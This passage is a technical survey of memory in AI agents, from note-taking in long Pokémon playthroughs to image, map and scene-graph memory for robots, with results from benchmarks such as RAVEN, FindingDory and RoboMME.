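Developers have also let agents play whole games in public, often for weeks. The most popular choice has been Pokémon, where the screen shows only the area around the character and a playthrough takes far more steps than fit in a context window. These runs show how agents use memory over a long period, but almost none has a matching run without memory.

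The program that connects a model to a game, called a harness, can supply information that a human player would have to read from the screen or remember. The amount of help has varied greatly:

| Run | Result | Help beyond plain screenshots | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Finished Pokémon Blue | A grid on the screen; the character's position, its team and the map layout as data | A map of explored areas, kept by the harness |
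| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Finished Pokémon Red | Marks on walkable tiles; a tool for zooming in | Notes and saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Finished Pokémon FireRed | None | Not published |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026, independent run | Reached the first badge in FireRed | None | Notes, and a summary every 20 turns |

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* (2025) describes the data that Gemini received while playing. The project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), explains that the harness supplied a map because models at the time couldn't build mental maps. The agents in Crafter had to map their world themselves. In June 2025, after Gemini had first finished the game, the page still listed letting it write notes as a possible future feature.

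*Research Notes* (2025), an account of three models playing Pokémon Red, describes a smaller memory aid that helped less. The agent could attach permanent labels to map coordinates, for example to record where a door led. The benefits were "immediate but marginal". The agent no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team.

### Notes that helped and notes that hurt

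Newer models seem to take better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, mostly records of what characters had said, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 organised files and three gym badges, the game's main markers of progress. Opus 4.6 is also better at the game in other ways, so its notes may explain only part of its lead.

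Agents have also deleted notes they still needed. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) reports that Claude erased all its notes on the Mt. Moon cave because it wrongly believed it had got through. In a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an account of the Opus 4.7 run, a reader recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a floor switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then lost the note while tidying its memory.

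A false note can mislead an agent for a long time. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), describes an early test in which a small model wrote that "all movement directions fail". It relied on this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run, though it could have disproved the note by pressing a button. BeliefMem was designed to prevent this kind of self-reinforcing error. For later runs, qingze told the model to treat its notes as past guesses.

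In a later Gemini run described in *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent wrote a small program for choosing a destination from a menu, deleted the older one and added to its memory an instruction to trust the new program's output. It then called the program in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

### Playing from the screen, or from memory of a guide?

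Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) states that Fable 5 finished FireRed using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or steps.

qingze built a harness with the same restrictions and ran Fable 5 on a Chinese translation of the game. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The restrictions are unusual. Of nine public Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

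The model's reasoning showed that it also drew on knowledge from training, despite instructions not to rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon. Before the rival had chosen a Pokémon, the reasoning already included which one he would pick and that a battle would follow. Some of what looks like memory of the game world may therefore come from published guides in the training data.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze used the same harness and model on an unfamiliar Pokémon game, and Fable 5 made far less progress. It updated its notes about as often (66 times, compared with 68 before), but it wrote the word "blocked" 905 times instead of 264. The notes clearly did not make up for its missing knowledge of the game. The new game may also have been harder, and each game was run only once.

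More recent successes also depended on sparing the model some of the visual work. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev finished the game in September 2026 by picking from lists of choices, with Claude Opus 5 helping it out of dead ends. In October, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four agents with a shared memory had defeated Minecraft's final dragon in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and acted through Mineflayer, a code library that provides information about the game world as data. This was a single run, so it can't show how much the shared memory contributed.

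### What changed between the runs?

Claude's progress in Pokémon Red shows why such runs are hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in a cave called Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.7 got through. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this mainly to better vision. But according to the comment about the lost note, Opus 4.6 could see the switches but often dismissed them as decoration, and had forgotten what they looked like. The failure could have come from vision, reasoning or memory.

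The harness had also changed. It now let Opus 4.7 save screenshots for later reference, and the model once used one to identify a Pokémon Center it had mistaken for a shop. According to the post, this tool was useful but not decisive. The new harness also accepted more button presses per step, so the two models' step counts are not comparable.

Comparing matched runs with and without notes, as PAST-Bench does, would isolate the effect of memory. Anthropic reports one such comparison, in the card game *Slay the Spire*. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. This contradicts the pattern of stronger models gaining less, but the announcement doesn't include the scores used to calculate this ratio.

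Karten and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in Pokémon. They ran Gemini models at least three times with each of several harnesses. The minimal one had no memory store. Another started out the same way, but the model regularly reviewed its recent play and revised its instructions, memory, helper agents and small programs. In Pokémon Emerald, the runs covered 31 milestones up to the third gym:

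| Model | Minimal harness | Self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100% of milestones, $130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20% of milestones, $11 | At most 13%, at similar or higher cost |

The strong model reached almost every milestone without a store, and the self-revising harness mainly made its runs cheaper. The weakest model did worse with the harness. Since the harness revised four things at once, the savings can't be credited to memory alone. With or without the harness, the model also received a text map of the visible tiles, taken from the game's internal data, so it didn't have to read the layout from pictures.

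## Can stored images and maps fill the gap?

Gemini had a map of Pokémon Blue because its harness could read the layout from the game's data. A robot in a real building has no such data, so it has to build any map from its camera images. It could also keep the images themselves, but they take more resources to store and search than text, as Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, a survey of memory for agents that handle more than text.

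### Entries with a place and a time

ReMEmbR answers questions about what a robot has seen, such as "Where is the closest bathroom?", and can send the robot there. It doesn't store images. Anwar, Welsh and colleagues (2024), in *ReMEmbR*, describe four steps:

1. **Writing.** A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, writes a caption for every three seconds of video. A program stores the caption's embedding with the robot's position and the time.
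2. **Searching.** A language model reads the question and searches by text, by position or by time.
3. **Repeating.** If the retrieved entries don't answer the question, it searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. **Answering.** It returns text, a time, a duration or a pair of coordinates that the robot can drive to.

The researchers tested ReMEmbR on 210 questions about recordings that a robot made on a university campus. On recordings longer than seven minutes, GPT-4o answered 65% of the descriptive questions correctly with ReMEmbR and 55% when it read all the captions at once. Limiting ReMEmbR to one round of searching instead of several reduced the share of correct answers across all question types from 61% to 50%. ReMEmbR took about 25 seconds to answer a question about 21.5 minutes of video.

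In an office demonstration, a user asked for the soda machine and the robot drove to a water fountain. The captioning model had described the fountain as a "silver machine", and the store held no picture that could correct the mistake.

*RAVEN* stores each camera frame without a caption, along with the frame's embedding, the robot's position and the time. As in DualMem, a search for "a blue hat with a pink bow" can find the picture directly, but RAVEN can also search by place and time.

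Embeddings take up little space. A robot that stores one frame per second for eight hours needs about 118 megabytes for the embeddings, if each has 1,024 four-byte numbers, and 2.9 gigabytes for the frames themselves, at 100 kilobytes each. A robot can also store fewer frames. *RAVEN* kept about 90% of its performance with one frame roughly every eight seconds.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader, RAVEN correctly answered 80% of 157 questions about simulated rooms, compared with 55% for ReMEmbR and 77% for the same model given the frames directly. With the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, giving the model the frames directly was slightly more accurate than RAVEN (89% against 87%). The case for a searchable store is therefore strongest when the history is too long for the model to read.

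### One room seen from two positions

A folder of frames doesn't show whether two pictures contain the same mug. A scene graph has one entry for the mug however often the camera has seen it. Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, build one from a camera that also measures depth:

1. A model outlines every object in a frame, and another computes an embedding for each outline.
2. The program uses the depth readings and the robot's position to turn each outline into a cloud of points in the room.
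3. It compares the new object with stored objects that overlap it in space. It merges the new object with the best match or, if no match is good enough, adds a new entry.
4. After the last frame, a vision-language model describes each object from up to ten views, and a language model condenses the descriptions into one label.
5. The language model also labels relations between neighbouring objects, such as "a on b".

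To use the graph, a language model reads it as a list of labels and coordinates and picks the object that fits the request.

Suppose a robot stands at a kitchen door, at (0, 0), and faces north. It sees a sink 4 metres ahead and 2 to the left, at (−2, 4), and a mug 2 metres ahead and 1 to the right, at (1, 2). It then crosses the room to (1, 5) and turns to face south. The sink is now out of view, but the robot sees a mug 3 metres straight ahead and a microwave 3 metres ahead and 2 to its left. Its left is now east, so the microwave is at (3, 2). The mug is again at (1, 2), so the program treats the two sightings as one mug. The map also gives the distance from the sink to the microwave, √(5² + 2²) or about 5.4 metres, although neither view showed both. When agents in EMemBench counted trees, they had to do this kind of calculation unaided and often failed.

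Real measurements never agree exactly, so ConceptGraphs needs a score for each possible match:

match = (1 + cosine similarity) / 2 + overlap

The overlap is the share of the new object's points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of the stored object. The program merges the two if the score is above 1.1. Since the first term can't exceed 1, even a perfect likeness needs an overlap of more than 10%.

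Suppose the two views of the mug have a similarity of 0.8 and an overlap of 40%. The score is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the program merges them. If the robot misjudges its position by a few centimetres, the overlap might drop to 5% and the score to 0.95, and the map would then show two mugs instead of one.

The opposite error happens if a second, nearly identical mug touches the first. With a similarity of 0.96 and an overlap of 15%, the score is 1.13, so the program merges the two mugs into one object, pooling their points and averaging their embeddings. Later sightings of either mug will overlap this object almost completely, which makes the error hard to undo. A robot told to collect every mug could take one and stop.

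People who checked the graphs of seven indoor scenes judged 71% of the object labels and 88% of the relations correct. Each graph had up to five duplicates among 23 to 60 real objects. This kind of error was mostly absent from the graphs that Wang and colleagues made with a simulator in MeMoREval.

Building the graph also takes a lot of processing. A room with 54 objects can require 540 image descriptions and 54 summaries. But the labels are useful for requests that need reasoning, such as "something to drink other than soda". On ten such requests in a laboratory, a language model using the labels chose correctly every time, while a search by image embeddings never did.

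### People and things in a video

*Seeing, Listening, Remembering, and Reasoning* (Long, He and colleagues, 2025) describes M3-Agent, which builds a graph from video and sound, organised around entities such as people and objects. One process records events and general knowledge from the stream. Another handles requests by alternating between reasoning and searching the graph. An entry for a person could connect a face, a voice, an event ("put the mug in cabinet 3") and a habit ("drinks tea in the morning"). A wrong match would then do more damage than in a map of furniture, because it could attribute one person's habits to another.

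*Advancing Multimodal Agent Reasoning with Long-Term Neuro-Symbolic Memory* (2026) reports that M3-Agent scored 30.7% accuracy on questions about videos from a robot's point of view and 48.9% on questions about web videos. The agent only answers questions in these tests. Its graph also grows as it processes a continuous stream, and *StreamMeCo* (2026) is an attempt to compress it.

### Maps of danger and progress

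The records so far describe particular places and events. AtlasVA instead stores lessons from many attempts as coloured maps. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated navigation, robot-arm tasks and two grid puzzles. One puzzle was Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them, so a box in a corner is usually permanently stuck.

The memory has three layers: maps of dangerous and promising positions, up to six screenshots of past successes and failures, and a short list of rules in text. After each batch of attempts, a program updates the danger map:

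danger(p) = failed attempts that ended at position p / all failed attempts

If 4 of 10 failures ended with a box in the same corner, that corner gets a value of 0.4. The program averages this with older values and adds features calculated from the layout, such as corners and the shortest distance to a target. It builds the map of promising positions in a similar way from successful paths. The maps appear as images in every prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. The images lengthen each prompt, but the method doesn't need a stronger model to write the lessons.

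The maps also guide the agent's training, in which it loses reward for entering a dangerous position and gains it for moving to a more promising one. With this training, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from solving 14% of Sokoban puzzles to 79%. GPT-5 solved 70% without memory or this training.

A version with only the text rules barely reached 25% on Sokoban. On the robot-arm tasks it reached about 60%, while AtlasVA reached 100%. The text version also lacked the extra rewards, so the gap can't be credited to visual memory alone. In separate tests, performance fell when the researchers removed either the visual memory or the rewards, so both seem to have contributed.

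It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from remembered experience. A record of where boxes got stuck in one puzzle is little help in a puzzle with different walls. For new layouts, AtlasVA relies on features it calculates afresh, such as a map of distances to the target, which is already part of the solution.

### Acting on a long household history

Two earlier agents for Minecraft also used visual records to choose actions. JARVIS-1 (2023) stored successful plans with the scenes they were used in, and retrieved them for similar tasks and scenes. MrSteve (2024) recorded what it had seen, where and when, so it could return to something it had passed.

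*FindingDory* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests such memory in simulated homes. A scripted robot first moves between 2 and 11 objects around a home, producing a history of 400 to 3,500 frames. The tested agent is then told, for example, to go to the object it handled immediately after the mug. It has to choose a past frame that shows a suitable place to stand, and a separate program drives the robot there.

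GPT-4o chose a suitable frame in 27.3% of tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 25.7%. An agent that read text summaries of the video did worst. Tasks with several destinations were nearly impossible for every untrained model. Giving these models more frames didn't help and often made them worse. A Qwen model trained to pick the right frames reached about 50% and, unlike the untrained models, improved with longer videos.

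In later tests on the same benchmark, *RAVEN* compared captions and images more directly. Every method in this table used Gemini 2.5 Flash except random choice and the single best match, and the caption store used the same embedding model as RAVEN.

| Method | All 5,870 tasks | 596 tasks with long histories |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| Single best match to the instruction | 21.5% | 18.8% |
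| ReMEmbR (captions) | 27.2% | 25.0% |
| RAVEN (images) | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Frames given directly to the model | 38.2% | 28.2% |

Images scored seven to eight points higher than captions. RAVEN scored lower than direct reading overall but higher on the long histories, which averaged about 3,000 frames. It retrieved only 7% of those frames per task. The best score in the table was still below 40%.

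After choosing the right frame, the agent still has to reach the object. When Yadav and colleagues included this step, successes fell by a quarter with a program that used a map of the home, and by more with a trained program that steered by images. The trained program sometimes stopped where it could see the object but wasn't close enough to it.

### A small, checked record for robot arms

Robot arms need memory for shorter periods, but it must be exact. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 16 simulated tasks in which two identical camera views can require different actions. In one, the robot must uncover a cube of a given colour after containers have covered all the cubes and swapped places. In another, it must repeat a movement a set number of times. They compared 14 forms of memory in the same robot policy, π₀.₅, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.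 No form was best at every task. Text was good for counting and short tasks, while visual features mattered for timing and for copying a movement.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexMem*, take the text approach further and keep a very small record of the task's state. In one of their real-robot tasks, a green lamp flashes one to three times, and the robot must then scoop beans into a tray that many times. The system works as follows:

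1. **Detecting.** A simple program measures how green the lamp's part of the picture is. It counts a flash when the value rises above one threshold, and waits for it to fall below a lower one before it can count another.
2. **Checking.** If the robot itself should have caused an event, the system looks for evidence before recording it. It counts a pour only if the wrist joint has actually turned and returned. In RoboMME, a small trained network checks the camera images instead.
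3. **Recording.** The record contains entries such as "2 of 3 pours completed" or "banana → left bin".
4. **Instructing.** When the record changes, a template or a vision-language model writes the next short instruction for the policy.

ReflexMem succeeded in all 30 trials of a bean-scooping task, while the best of four other systems succeeded in half. On a second task, remembering which closed bin held an object, both ReflexMem and a system that keeps selected frames succeeded in all 30 trials.

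The table shows success rates on RoboMME. The "permanence" group covers hidden objects, and the "reference" group covers objects the robot must recognise from an earlier cue.

| Memory | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Past instructions as text | 38.0% | 39.3% | 31.6% | 21.9% | 32.7% |
| Sampled frames | 65.2% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
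| SimpleMemVLA (video) | 91.5% | 96.0% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 88.3% |
| ReflexMem | 91.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| True state from the simulator | 95.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 96.0% |

Memory explains only part of the rise from 17.9% to 92.9%. ReflexMem and the version with the true state also used scripted motion routines, which carried out much or most of the movement on five tasks. When the policy carried out every movement itself, ReflexMem succeeded in 80.9% of episodes, still far more often than the policy without memory.

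In the version without motion routines, success fell from 80.9% to 47.0% when the system skipped the check before recording and assumed that each step had finished after its usual number of actions. The system also had to sample frames frequently, because each flash lasts about 0.3 seconds. In recordings of the bean task, a program that sampled one frame per second recovered the right number of flashes only 8.6% of the time, while six frames per second were enough. A store that saves a frame every few seconds would miss most flashes, even if its images were sharp.

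ReflexMem uses camera images to write a symbolic record, and for these tasks the policy later needs only a count or a location. A few facts, such as an object's original position, are awkward to put into words, so the system draws them on the current camera image. This approach works because the system knows in advance what to record. A coding agent configures the programs for each task, using the instruction and training examples. The robot in MeMoREval could not have prepared this way because it learned only afterwards whether anyone wanted the orange mug.

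Raw video needs less preparation and can do nearly as well. SimpleMemVLA, which gives the policy past video, scored less than five points below ReflexMem on the RoboMME benchmark. On five tasks from a second benchmark, RMBench, it scored 91.6% to ReflexMem's 88.0%. It took 0.68 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.2 for ReflexMem, but the two ran on different hardware.

### Choosing frames before anyone asks

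A robot that doesn't know its future tasks could keep whatever surprises it. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, use a video model that summarises the latest 64 frames as a list z of 1,024 numbers. They compare each number with its recent average μ and standard deviation σ, and take the mean over all D numbers:

surprise = (1/D) Σ |z − μ| / σ

If a number is usually around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.35 adds 3 to the surprise because it is three standard deviations above the usual value. The program saves eight frames when the surprise peaks above a threshold, which depends on how much the surprise normally varies. On the campus recordings, it saved 1.7% of all frames.

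The researchers added these frames to an existing scene-graph memory and compared them with equal numbers of frames chosen in other ways:

| Frames added to the scene graph | Correct answers | Error in position | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| At random | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| At surprising moments | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

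More than half of the gain in correct answers came from having any frames at all. Choosing surprising frames added 3.5 points and was the only method that reduced the error in time. With the extra frames, the model processed 13% more tokens.

Surprise is a poor guide to what to save when the important thing looks ordinary, such as keys lying on a table. *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) describes a related failure on a task where a robot must remember a colour. The system saved a frame whenever the robot's plan changed sharply. With a strict threshold, it saved the frame showing the colour in fewer than 20% of episodes for one robot policy and in none for another. A looser threshold raised these rates to 48% and 85%, but also stores more frames.

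Surprise may not be much better than a simpler rule for choosing what to store. *Dreamcatcher* (2026) uses surprise to decide which parts of a video to keep, and scored 78.9 on a question-answering test. Keeping the parts that had changed most since the previous frame scored 77.1. *SVMemAgent* (2026) trains a small model to choose frames, with rewards based on four questions per video. Running the model adds only 16 milliseconds per frame. It doesn't see the question when it chooses, but the training questions determine what it learns to keep.

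### When the reader is the weak point

An agent can retrieve a useful frame and still fail to use it. *RAVEN* tested the same image store with several readers and with no reader, where the answer was the picture that best matched the question.

| Reader | 21 questions about real places | 157 questions about simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (best match) | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.0% | 26.1% |
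| Gemma 3 27B | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.4% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3% | 75.6% |

With Qwen as the reader, the system did less than half as well as with no reader. A plain search had put the right picture first for about two-thirds of the questions, so Qwen must often have misread or rejected it, or replaced a good search with a worse one. The scores don't show which of these happened. Gemini and GPT-5.2 did much better with the same store. *RAVEN* suggests that a robot that has to work offline with a medium-sized open model may do better to skip the reader and go straight to the best match.
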